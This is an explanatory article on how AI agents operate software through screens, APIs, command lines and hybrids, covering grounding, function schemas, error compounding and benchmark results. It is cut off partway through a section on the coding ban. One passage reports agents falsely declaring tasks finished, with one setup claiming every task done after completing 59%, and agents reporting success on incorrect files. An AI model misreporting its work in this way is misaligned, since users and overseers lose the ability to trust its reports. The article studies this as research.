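# GUI Agents, API Agents and Hybrids: How AI Agents Operate Software

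## What are GUI agents and API agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal by taking actions and reading the results. If the goal involves a calendar, a spreadsheet or a website, the agent needs a way to operate that software. A GUI agent uses the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that people use, by clicking, typing, dragging and scrolling. An API agent calls functions through an application programming interface (API), a set of named operations that the software, or a wrapper around it, offers to other programs. Each operation has a list of the inputs it accepts. A hybrid agent can use both the GUI and APIs within one task.

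### The agent loop

Both kinds of agent run the same loop. The agent receives an observation of the computer, the model picks an action, other software carries the action out, and the agent observes again. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2026), write this down in the standard notation for intelligent agents. At step *t* the computer is in a state *sₜ*, and the agent receives only a partial view of it, the observation *oₜ*. A screenshot, for example, shows the application in the foreground, while the state includes every running process. Given the user's instruction *i* and the history *hₜ* of earlier observations and actions, the agent draws its next action *aₜ* from a policy π:

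*aₜ* ~ π( · | *oₜ*, *i*, *hₜ* )

In most current agents, the policy is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. The action space is the set of actions the model may output, and the trajectory is the record of all observations and actions during a task. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps.

A language model only produces text, so separate software called a harness has to supply the tools, run the actions and return the results. In function calling, as Simon Willison (2023) described it, the model returns structured text naming the function to run, and the developer's code runs it and passes the result back. For a click, the model similarly writes a screen position and the harness moves the pointer there.

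The two kinds of agent differ in their inputs and outputs. A GUI agent usually receives a screenshot and may also receive the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen controls that operating systems and browsers provide for screen readers. It then has to match an intended target, such as "the Save button", to a position or control on the screen, a step researchers call grounding. An API agent receives text describing the available functions, along with the text returned by the last function it called.

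A command-line interface (CLI) is also text in both directions: the user types commands and the computer prints results. GUIs displaced it for most people because they are easier to learn. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that the command line can still be more streamlined for repetitive work. Designers made this trade-off for human users, and it may or may not suit a language model.

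The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools and data to AI agents, which lets a developer write a tool once and connect it to many agents.

### One meeting, scheduled two ways

The Microsoft paper *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a one-hour Google Calendar meeting at 4:00 PM on March 8.

The API agent has a list of functions in its prompt, and one of them creates calendar events. The model matches the request to that function, fills in the inputs, and outputs something like this:

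`create_event(title="LLM Agent", start="March 8, 4:00 PM", minutes=60)`

The harness sends the call and the user's credentials to the calendar service, which replies with a confirmation or an error. If the call succeeds, the job takes a single action.

The GUI agent opens the calendar page in a browser and receives a screenshot. It looks for March 8, clicks the 4:00 PM slot, and receives another screenshot showing a form. It clicks the title field, types the title, checks that the end time is 5:00 PM, corrects it if necessary, and clicks Save. Another screenshot should then show the meeting on the calendar. Each action can take its own turn of the loop, and an early problem, such as a wrong day or a pop-up over the form, affects every later step.

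The short version works only if somebody has written the function, the user has granted access, and the function covers what the user wants. If the user also wants the meeting in green and the function has no input for color, the API agent can't do it. The GUI agent needs only a page that a person could use and a logged-in browser.

### Four things called an "API"

The calendar call above goes to an interface that the application's own maker publishes. People who write about agents use "API" for that and for several other arrangements, and the differences turn out to affect results a great deal. "Programmatic interface" is a safer umbrella term. It covers at least these four:

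- A native application API comes from the maker of the software, who decides which operations to include and keeps them working from one version to the next.
- A tool server is a separate program that offers an agent a menu of tools, often over MCP. What happens behind each tool is up to whoever wrote the server.
- A skill layer is a fixed set of commands, written for one application, through which an agent may operate it. The CLI-Anything project, for instance, packages desktop applications as command-line tools for agents.
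- Code or shell access lets the agent write and run programs of its own. Nobody fixes the list of operations in advance, and the agent can often change a file without involving the application at all.

You can't tell much about what an agent is doing from the label "tool server". *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system for long desktop tasks that has an MCP server inside a virtual machine, with tools for clicking, typing, dragging and pressing hotkeys. An agent that calls those tools is technically making function calls, but it is operating the screen. The same system also has a component that bypasses the screen by running shell commands.

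Skill layers vary in coverage, the share of an application's functions that a programmatic interface exposes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GUI vs. CLI* by giving GUI agents and CLI agents, which use a skill layer, the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Both groups had the same starting states and the same verifiers, which are programs that check whether the software's final state meets the task's requirements. The GUI agents could use only the screen. The CLI agents had to make their changes through the application's skills and commands, and were instructed not to edit the output files directly.

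The best GUI agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best CLI agent 48.2%. The skills as supplied could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checkpoints in the verifiers, a figure that isn't directly comparable with the pass rates, which count whole tasks. After the researchers repaired the missing skills, CLI success on the same tasks rose to 69.3%, above the best GUI agent. They treat this result as an upper bound because they used the verifiers to find out what was missing, which an ordinary developer could not do. Before the repair, the best CLI agent's pass rate ranged from 9.8% on graphics debugging to 100% on tasks in a game editor.

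Results also vary when agents can use code freely. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents on 343 tasks that could be done from a terminal. The GUI agents passed more tasks than the CLI agent, even though the CLI agent could combine skills with shell commands and Python scripts. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the opposite. Three agents with only a shell all beat three GUI agents, but the 45 tasks were designed around the strengths of the command line, such as filtering many items by several conditions at once. These three studies tested different interfaces on different tasks, so their results seem contradictory if read as verdicts on "APIs" in general.

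GUI agents and API agents can both write code, so code alone does not show which kind an agent is. In some test environments, a GUI agent clicks by writing a line of Python, which a library turns into mouse movements. The agent is still operating the screen, because the code controls only the mouse and keyboard. If the same agent writes Python that opens a spreadsheet file and changes the cells, it has switched to a programmatic interface, though a person watching the screen might not notice any change.

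### From function calls to general agents

Before language models existed, companies already used scripts that clicked through other programs to test software and do routine office work. People had to repair those scripts by hand whenever a layout or workflow changed.

Agents built on language models mostly started on the API side. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) announced models trained to recognize when a request called for a function and to respond with the function's inputs in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. A request to email Anya about coffee next Friday would become a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. The model chose from functions that the developer had described beforehand.

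Screen operation was much weaker at that point. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark released in April 2024, measures it with 369 tasks in real applications on Ubuntu, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Each task has a script that checks the result. The median task took human testers roughly two minutes, and they completed about 72% of the tasks. The best model completed 12.24%.

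The first screen-operating products from the large AI companies followed within a year. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use* (October 2024) announced a public beta of the feature for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic said it was teaching the model general computer skills, whereas developers had previously built a specific tool for each job. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, or 22.0% when allowed more steps, and it had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser. In *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI advertised that the model behind Operator needed no APIs specific to an operating system or to the web.

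Operator remained a pure GUI agent for about six months. In July 2025 OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes as having a visual browser, a text-based browser, a terminal, direct API access and connectors to users' other services. By 2026 this mix of tools was normal for general-purpose agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, names Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as agents that browse the web, manage files, write and run code, and operate desktop applications.

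Scores rose just as fast, though the benchmark changed in the meantime. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a repaired version of OSWorld in July 2025, after outside users had reported about 300 problems. Websites had changed or had started blocking automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some checking scripts rejected correct solutions. OSWorld-Verified replaced the original in place, so many people still call it "OSWorld", and scores from before and after the repair are not strictly comparable. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The same model finished 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's own 108 tasks, which are much longer and take humans a median of about 1.6 hours.

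An OSWorld score depends on the step limit and the agent framework as well as the model. In XLANG Lab's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take, while a more elaborate agent framework built around o3 reached 56.0%. A high score is also good evidence that an agent can complete short computer tasks, but weaker evidence that it can use a mouse well, because many of the tasks require little or no clicking. The research group Epoch AI reviewed each task and judged that about 15% need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. It also found models installing spreadsheet libraries even when their harness gave them no separate tool for running code.

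### The conventional comparison

The usual account of how the two kinds of agent differ comes from the same Microsoft paper as the calendar example. Zhang and colleagues compare them on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | API agents | GUI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Text-based function calls | Screenshots or accessibility trees |
| Reliability | Generally higher, given well-defined functions | Lower, because of visual errors and layout changes |
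| Efficiency | One call can complete a complex task | Several user-like actions for the same result |
| Availability | Only functions that developers have exposed | Anything visible on the screen |
| Flexibility | Bound by existing functions | Adaptable to new or unexposed features |
| Security | Controls on each function | Riskier, because of broad access to the interface |
| Maintainability | Stable while versions remain stable | Prone to break when the interface changes |
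| Transparency | Often hidden from the user | Visible step by step |
| Human-like interaction | None | Imitates a user's actions |

API agents call functions, which developers can test, version and protect with individual access checks. GUI agents use screens made for people, which have redundant elements and distractions, change without notice, and may put a destructive button beside a harmless one. Their errors can also compound because they take many steps. But GUI agents can use software that has no API, which is common on phones, and the user can watch them work and interrupt.

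Zhang and colleagues made these claims in March 2025, based on concepts and earlier literature rather than experiments of their own. Some of the claims also have conditions that are easy to overlook. For example, they say API agents are more reliable "with well-defined endpoints", where an endpoint is the address at which a program accepts a particular call. The incomplete skills that Zhou and colleagues started from show how much this claim depends on that condition.

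The paper also defines an API agent narrowly, as one that picks from a predefined set of functions, and expressly excludes agents that write full programs. Several rows of the table follow almost directly from that definition. An agent with a shell is not limited to the functions that developers chose to expose, so the entries on availability and flexibility describe it badly. The security entry fits it even less well, since there may be no short list of permitted operations to put controls on.

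## How does each kind of agent carry out an action?

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. It adds three things to the states, observations and actions of the agent loop:

- The transition function *P*(*sₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*) gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*. In a computer task, the software itself plays this role.
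- The observation function *O*(*oₜ* | *sₜ*) determines which part of the state reaches the agent.
- The reward *R* scores the outcome, usually by running a verifier at the end.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that could affect what happens next, even a half-finished download in the background.

*HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to a desktop, where the agent observes the current screenshot and any text its last command printed. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to function calling, where the hidden state includes what the user really wants, the code behind each tool, and whether each service is working. An API agent therefore has a partial view too. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on software for managing customer records, the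 agent reads what its tools return but never sees the underlying records directly.

Actions have the same form on both sides, a type plus parameters:

| | GUI agent | API agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Screenshot, sometimes with the accessibility tree | Tool descriptions, returned data, error messages |
| Action | Kind of input and its details, such as a click at (405, 157) | Function and its arguments, such as `create_event` with a title and a time |
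| Transition | The application responds to a mouse or keyboard event | The function runs |

A GUI agent has a short list of action types that works for any program. The computer tool in OpenAI's developer guide has nine: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press keys, type, wait and take a screenshot. What an action does depends almost entirely on its parameters, and a position is meaningful only for a particular screenshot. An API agent has one action type for each tool, so its list changes whenever a developer adds or removes a tool. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) formalizes this by giving each version *v* of the tools its own action space.

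The exact names of the actions matter slightly, because models learn them in training. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced OpenAI-style mouse commands with Anthropic-style ones, and GPT-5.4's average score on OSWorld fell from 65.6% to 63.6%.

### One step on the screen

Suppose that a GUI agent has filled in the calendar form and now has to click Save. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for developers who use Claude this way, describes what the harness has to do around the model. One step goes as follows:

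1. The harness captures the screen and shrinks the image if it is over the model's size limit.
2. The model reads the image along with the task and the history, and picks the next thing to do, which is to press Save.
3. The model grounds the target by working out where in the image the Save button is.
4. The model writes the action as text. In Anthropic's format it names the tool `left_click` and gives the input `{"coordinate": [512, 742]}`.
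5. The harness converts the position to the real screen and sends a mouse event to the operating system. If the screenshot had half the screen's width and height, the click goes to (1024, 1484).
6. The harness waits for the application to respond. Anthropic's sample code allows half a second.
7. The harness captures a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

After a click, the harness returns a short text such as "OK", which confirms only that it sent the mouse event. If the click landed two pixels outside the button, the reply is the same, and the agent has to detect the miss from the next screenshot. The length of the wait before that screenshot is a guess. If the page takes longer to respond, the screenshot shows the old form, and the agent may click Save again.

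The conversion in step 5 often causes trouble because models don't all use the same coordinate system. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) needed three sets of instructions for the same Android screenshots. Claude used a frame 705 units wide and 1,567 high, two specialized models used actual pixel coordinates, and all the others used a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. If a harness mixes these up, every click will miss in the same direction.

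Shrinking the image also loses detail. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 screenshot. Claude can zoom in on one region before it clicks. Zooming doesn't help if the target is missing from the image, as with some dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the captured browser area.

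### Grounding, then and now

*GoClick* (2026) defines grounding as a function *c* = *g*(*I*, *L*) that takes a screenshot *I* and a description *L* of the target and returns a point or box *c*. The description may refer to position ("the button at the top right"), appearance ("the blue submit button") or purpose ("the login field"). Benchmarks typically count an answer as correct if the predicted point, or the center of the predicted box, falls inside the true box. The task is harder than finding objects in photographs because screenshots are large and the targets are small and often look alike.

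Many early agents avoided writing coordinates. One method, set-of-marks, drew a numbered box around every control. The model answered with a number, and the harness looked up the matching position, so the model could choose only controls that had a box. The original OSWorld experiments included a set-of-marks agent that took its boxes from accessibility data, while a tool called OmniParser found the controls in the screenshot.

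In other agents, a general model wrote a description such as "the blue Save button", and a separate grounding model returned the button's position. *GlassGround* (2026) traces the change from grounding models such as UGround, which learned from large collections of screenshots, to agents such as Aguvis and UI-TARS, which can find the position themselves.

Current general models write coordinates directly. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 81.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of small targets in high-resolution professional software, when the model is allowed to zoom in. OpenAI shut down its specialized model for operating computers on July 23, 2026, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, and its general models now do the job. Anthropic found no reliable gain from drawing a coordinate grid over screenshots for its own models.

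Outside help can still be useful on dense screens. For example, *GUI-Lens* (2026) proposes guiding a general model to its target through a series of crops, similar to zooming.

Agents now fail more often at deciding what to do than at finding where to click. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs by their best GUI agent. In 61.3% of them, the main fault was a workflow error, such as doing things in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping early. In the other 38.7%, the agent didn't find or operate the right control, and only some of these failures were grounding errors in the strict sense.

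*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 3,483 questions about 292 applications, marking the relevant control in each picture so that the test didn't depend on grounding. The models generally knew what a control was for, but they were worse at identifying the system's state, predicting what an action would do, and judging whether a task was finished.

### One function call

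Developers describe each function to an API agent in a schema, which gives the function's name, an explanation in ordinary language, and the name and type of each input. One for the calendar function could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Add an event to the user's calendar.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":   {"type": "string"},
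      "start":   {"type": "string", "description": "Local date and time"},
      "minutes": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "start", "minutes"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

For the meeting on March 8, the model's call would then be:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {"title": "LLM Agent", "start": "2025-03-08T16:00", "minutes": 60}
}
```

The harness can check this call against the schema before running it. It could reject the call if `minutes` contained the word "sixty" or if the model had added a color. If the call is valid, the harness runs the function and returns the result, such as the new event's ID or an error message, with an identifier that ties it to the call.

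The agent knows a function only through its description, so a bad description can mislead it much as a confusing screen can mislead a GUI agent. *AgentRobustBench* tested this by altering 199 function-calling problems in 22 ways. Typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, but misleading information about which of several similar tools to use lowered it by roughly 40%. Most of the 21 models tested were small open ones, so these figures may overstate the problem for the best current models.

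Filling in the inputs can be difficult without a GUI, because a GUI fills in many values automatically. A calendar form, for example, opens with a date, a duration and a default calendar already selected. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, CLI agents working through a skill layer sometimes created the right object but gave it the wrong name or identifier. The application would have given a person using the GUI the correct one.

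Error messages are one of the advantages of function calls. An agent can use "Parameter X no longer valid" to work out what to fix, and it can slow down after a rate-limit error. Models don't always use these messages, though. *AgentRobustBench* also replaced the result of the first call with a temporary error, such as a timeout or a refused login, and gave the model another turn. Calling the correct tool again earned full credit, but accuracy still fell by about 30%.

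A timeout is harder to handle than a clear rejection. The calendar may have created the event before the connection failed, so a second call could create a duplicate. The agent has to check the calendar before retrying, just as a GUI agent has to check the screen after clicking.

### Acting on named controls

Using the accessibility tree is a middle way between clicking on pixels and calling an application's functions. For each control, the tree lists a role (such as button or text field), a name, a current value, a state such as "checked", and the operations the control supports. An agent can act on an entry without giving coordinates. OpenAI's guide has a browser example of the same idea, in which the agent receives an element with the reference `save`, the role `button` and the label "Create badge", and clicks it by naming `save`.

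Wang and colleagues built a desktop interface of this kind. Their software gives each control a short reference such as `r12`. When the agent acts on `r12`, the software looks for that control in the running application and does not act if the control has disappeared or another has taken its place. After the action, it returns a list of changes, such as a checkbox going from unchecked to checked. The agent gets exact values as text instead of having to read them from a picture.

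These actions work only if the application's developers have described its controls properly. Content that an application draws itself, such as a canvas, may have no entries in the tree. Rows far down a long list may be missing until someone scrolls to them, and several controls can share a name. In one recorded task in the image editor GIMP, the agent typed "Square" into a field, but the tree didn't show the new value. The agent took a screenshot, saw the text in the field, and used the tree again to press OK.

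The tree can also be far too long. For one window of the note-taking program Obsidian, the unprocessed tree was 30,526 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), and Wang and colleagues cut it to 1,237.

They also removed each part in turn and tested GPT-5.4 on 361 OSWorld tasks. Removing the accessibility tools lowered the average score from 65.6% to 62.8%. Removing screenshots and mouse input didn't measurably change the score, but the agent needed 12% more steps. In every version of the test, the agent could do some tasks with code and a shell, so this result doesn't show that agents can do without the screen.

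The best choice may also depend on the model. GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tools for 80% of its desktop tool calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and mouse input for 94%.

### How errors add up

A function call usually does more than a click. On the phone tasks in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, which favored the command line, agents with a shell averaged 10.7 steps and GUI agents averaged 18.6. In a more extreme case from *CUA-Universe* (2026), the task was to change how the cursor behaves during debugging in the code editor VS Code. A GUI-only agent searched the settings pages until it used up its 60 actions. An agent that also had a shell found the setting with 12 GUI actions and used 5 commands to write the new value into the settings file and check it.

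The number of steps matters because each step can fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes all *n* steps with probability *qⁿ*. With *q* = 0.99, it finishes 95% of 5-step tasks, 74% of 30-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. To finish half of the 300-step tasks, it would need a *q* of about 0.998.

The calculation favors bigger steps only if they are about as reliable as small ones. A single function call that works 90% of the time is worse than five clicks that each work 99% of the time. The step counts from the phone study explain only part of the gap in success rates. At *q* = 0.99 they predict rates of 90% and 83%, but the actual gap was wider. The study attributes much of the difference to GUI agents losing track of information when they move between apps, since each screenshot shows only one app.

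Both assumptions behind *qⁿ* are wrong in practice. Agents can often recover, so one failure need not ruin the task. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, its chance of getting past each step is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. With *q* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, this is 0.999, and the success rate over 300 steps rises from 5% to 74%. A small improvement in noticing mistakes can therefore raise the success rate more than a small improvement in clicking.

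An agent can't recover from every mistake. It can't unsend an email, for example, and repairs use up steps. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, Gemini 3.8 Flash with an older desktop interface hit the 100-step limit on 148 tasks.

Errors are also not independent. When GPT-5.4 used Wang and colleagues' interface without written guidance, the software rejected 17.4% of its desktop calls because the arguments had the wrong form. This happened at least once in 601 of 1,083 runs, and in 484 of those the agent repeated the same kind of mistake on the same tool. Most of the errors came from a few misunderstandings, and a short guide to the interface reduced the rejections to 1.4% and the runs with repeated mistakes to four. When errors cluster like this, more runs avoid them entirely than *qⁿ* predicts, but the affected runs are much harder to recover.

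### Several actions before the next look

A model doesn't have to look at the screen after every action. In batching, it issues an ordered list of actions, and the harness runs them one after another before the model sees the result. The Qwen report writes the output at step *t* as a sequence:

**a***ₜ* = (*aₜ*⁽¹⁾, …, *aₜ*⁽ᴷ⁾)

When *K* = 1, this is ordinary single-step operation. In a typical batch, the agent clicks a search box, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot. Over 40% of Qwen-UI-Agent's outputs in computer tasks are batches, and Wang and colleagues' tools accept up to 64 actions at a time. The main advantage of batching is that the model runs less often, which saves time and money.

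The model plans the whole batch from one observation, so later actions can go wrong if the screen changes partway through. Suppose the click on the search box opens a cookie notice. The text may then go into the wrong field or nowhere, and a further click may press a button on the notice. Anthropic tells developers to run the actions in order, stop at the first failure, and report the skipped actions to the model so that it can plan again. But the batch stops only if the harness detects the failure, and a click that hits the cookie notice still returns "OK".

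Some systems therefore check the screen again just before they act. Wang and colleagues' software compares the current window arrangement with the one in the last screenshot. If a window has opened, closed or moved, the software blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. This check would probably miss a web page that rearranged itself inside an unchanged window. A sample program in OpenAI's guide handles that case by confirming, just before clicking, that the position is still inside the intended control. The agent can also put a wait into the batch, such as "continue when the Export window appears", and the batch stops if the window never appears.

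API agents can combine several actions into one step by writing a program. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the model writes code that calls several tools in turn and prints only the parts of the results it needs. Unlike a plain list of clicks, such a program can act on intermediate results, for example by checking whether a time slot is free before creating an event. OpenAI now also recommends code for screen control with GPT-6 Astra, partly because it allows loops and conditions within one call.

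Batching reduces the number of times the model runs but not the number of actions, and each action can still fail. If the second of ten clicks misses and nothing detects it, the agent may learn of the mistake only after the other eight clicks have changed something else.

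## How much software can each kind operate, and how well?

An agent can fail at a task because its interface offers no way to do it, or because there was a way and the agent made a mistake. Reach is the range of software and functions that an agent can act on at all. Competence is how often it finishes the tasks within that range. A success rate combines them:

success rate = share of tasks the interface makes possible × success rate on those tasks

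Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, give enough detail to separate the two factors for one API agent. They gave the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 368 tasks in eight desktop applications, including the map program QGIS and the 3D program Blender. The agent used skill layers generated with CLI-Anything and had three attempts at each task. It completed 64 tasks (17.4%). They traced 98.7% of the failures to missing commands and only 1.3% to mistakes by the agent. So about 68 tasks were possible with the available commands, and the agent completed 94% of them. These were probably the simpler tasks, but a better model could still have completed only about four more, because the other 300 needed commands that did not exist.

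GUI agents tend to have the opposite problem. They can reach nearly every function that a person can, and they fail through mistakes.

### Why so much software has no usable API

Most office and consumer software has a GUI because its users need one. An API is an additional product that somebody has to design, document, secure and maintain, and many makers never had enough demand from programmers to justify the work. Most desktop applications have no general-purpose command line, according to Wu and colleagues, and the command lines that do exist often do little more than import and export files. Some applications also have a software development kit (SDK), a code library that usually covers much more, but an agent has to write code to use it.

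On phones the obstacle is often commercial. Zhang and colleagues note that mobile developers commonly restrict outside access to their APIs to keep control of their own ecosystems. A food delivery company, for example, may have a complete API that its own app uses all day and that no outside agent may call. (Some services also refuse agents that come in through the screen.)

Old business systems may have no API. Zhang and colleagues describe an accounting program in which producing a financial report requires clicking through several menus and dialog boxes. A vendor can wrap those clicks in a function that an API agent can call, such as `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`, but the wrapper still depends on the old screens and produces only that report. A larger process may need both interfaces. In their example of a bank approving loans, the credit check goes through a secure API, but the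 customer record system may have no API for updates.

A GUI agent can at least attempt all of these jobs. UiPath, which sells automation software, tested agents on imitations of business systems, including SAP's stock screens, Workday, Salesforce and the expense system Concur. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that five agents completed 67% to 85% of 136 simple interactions, such as choosing a date or filling in a form. They completed 9% to 19% of 90 complex workflows, which included copying data between sources as well as tasks in the imitation business systems. People who had never used the applications completed 97.9% of the simple interactions and 61.2% of the complex workflows.

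Those results date from November 2025, and models have since become much better at short computer tasks. Long tasks remain difficult. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, even though it could see and operate the software it needed.

### What the screen leaves out

A screenshot may not show whether a file has been saved to disk, the value of a setting in a closed dialog, or the internal name of an object that is labeled differently on screen. An agent can find some of this information by opening more windows, but it first has to realize that it needs to.

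In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, a GUI agent had to add three labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity and export them as a text file. It placed the labels at the right times, went through an export dialog and declared the task finished, but the text file did not exist. The agent could not have seen its mistake in the main window, where the labels were correct.

Agents often say they have finished a task when they haven't. In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation websites that record every meaningful event, such as adding two tickets to a basket, and compared the records with the agents' declarations. Across 24 combinations of model and harness, the gap between tasks declared finished and tasks completed reached 41 percentage points, with one combination declaring every task finished after completing 59%. Some of these agents could read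 the page's underlying structure as well as its appearance, so visual errors don't fully explain the false declarations.

API agents can also miss their own errors. Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which an agent working through an SDK reported that it had finished but had saved an incorrect file. In 416 of them, the agent had independently read back some of its result and still missed the error. The SDK can make checking difficult. QGIS, for instance, has a function that sets the angle of a fill symbol but none that returns it. When the researchers told an agent using their own command set not to use the commands for inspecting results, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%.

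Besides filling in defaults, a GUI presents operations in roughly the order a person needs them and grays out the ones that don't apply. Zhou and colleagues argue that the interface therefore already contains much of the knowledge of how to carry out a task, while a skill layer has to supply it separately.

### The same 440 tasks through both interfaces

Most benchmarks can't compare the two kinds of agent, because they test each on different software with different tasks. The 440-task study by Zhou and colleagues uses the same goals, starting states and verifiers for both. It started with tasks from *OpenComputer* and kept only applications that had CLI-Anything skills. Every application therefore has some kind of programmatic interface, so the sample favors API agents more than software in general would.

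Many of the original instructions explained where to click, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the outcome. One Audacity task, for example, asks for three mono tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order. The researchers also removed tasks that made sense in only one interface, added others to restore the balance, and checked the set by hand.

The researchers used prompts to restrict each side's agents to their own interface. The CLI agents could use a shell only to find and run skills and application commands and to inspect files. A task counted as passed only if it met all the verifier's checks.

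Three models took the test in both forms:

| Model | GUI agent | CLI agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

All three did far better through the GUI than through the CLI. Part of each gap could come from the difference in harnesses, because the CLI agents ran inside Codex and Claude Code, the coding harnesses of OpenAI and Anthropic, while the GUI agents ran in a screenshot harness.

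GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the same skills, so the older model must have left many usable skills unused. The study has no GUI result for GPT-5.5, so its headline comparison, 59.1% against 48.2%, is between an older model using the screen and a newer one using the command line. Not all weaker models benefited from having a screen. The open models Kimi-K2.6, EvoCUA-32B and Qwen3.5-27B scored 38.6%, 23.9% and 19.3% as GUI agents.

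The overall scores hide large differences between kinds of work. The last column below gives the results after the researchers repaired the skills:

| Workflow | GUI agent (GPT-5.4) | CLI agent (GPT-5.5) | CLI agent, repaired skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
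| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Across categories, the best GUI agent's success rate ranged from 42.9% to 88.2%, and the best CLI agent's from 9.8% to 100%. Some categories have few tasks. Judging by the percentages, game development has 19 and the web has 17, so one more success on the web would raise an agent's score by about six percentage points.

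The CLI agent won even in visual design and CAD, where the screen might seem the better interface. Many of those tasks involve drawings whose important properties are structural. One task is to make a four-page diagram in draw.io, with named pages, labeled boxes and a few connecting lines. All of the CLI agents using the original skills passed it, because they had commands for adding a page, a shape and a connector. All of the GUI agents failed. In the runs that the researchers describe, they ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn.

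The reverse happened when agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. All the GUI agents succeeded using the program's ordinary label feature, while all the CLI agents failed because their skills could not reliably write labels into the saved project.

### What better skills would change

To find out how much the incomplete skills mattered, Zhou and colleagues rated the checkpoints in each application's verifier. A checkpoint is a single fact that the verifier tests, such as whether a track has a certain name. They marked a checkpoint "pass" if the existing skills could reliably produce the required state, "partial" if the skills could do so only in some cases, and "fail" if they never could. Coverage, the share of checkpoints marked "pass", was 37.6%. An agent can pass a larger share of tasks than this, since a task may need only a few of the checkpoints and a partly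 working skill may be enough.

GPT-5.5, working in Codex, then repaired every skill marked "partial" or "fail" and tested them against the real verifiers until coverage reached 100%. With the new skills, the CLI agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

Because the repair relied on the verifiers, the repaired skills cover every task in the test, but it is unknown how well they would work on other tasks. The 69.3% is therefore an upper bound on what this kind of repair could achieve for this agent. It is not a limit on CLI agents in general, because a stronger model might use the same skills better.

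Complete coverage also left almost a third of the tasks unsolved. When the researchers examined a sample of 80 failures from before the repair, they attributed 93.8% of them mainly to the skills. If those tasks had had no other obstacle, the repair should have raised the success rate to about 97%, but it achieved less than half of that improvement. Many of the blocked tasks were evidently hard in other ways too, since an agent with the right commands still has to choose and combine them correctly. This is clearest in the web tasks, where the success rate did not change. Scores fell slightly for documents, by three tasks, and for spreadsheets, by two.

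### What the coding ban leaves open

The study's CLI agents were coding agents, but their prompt forbade them to change a target file with Python, text-processing commands or any other general editing method. If no skill could do the task, they had to declare it infeasible.

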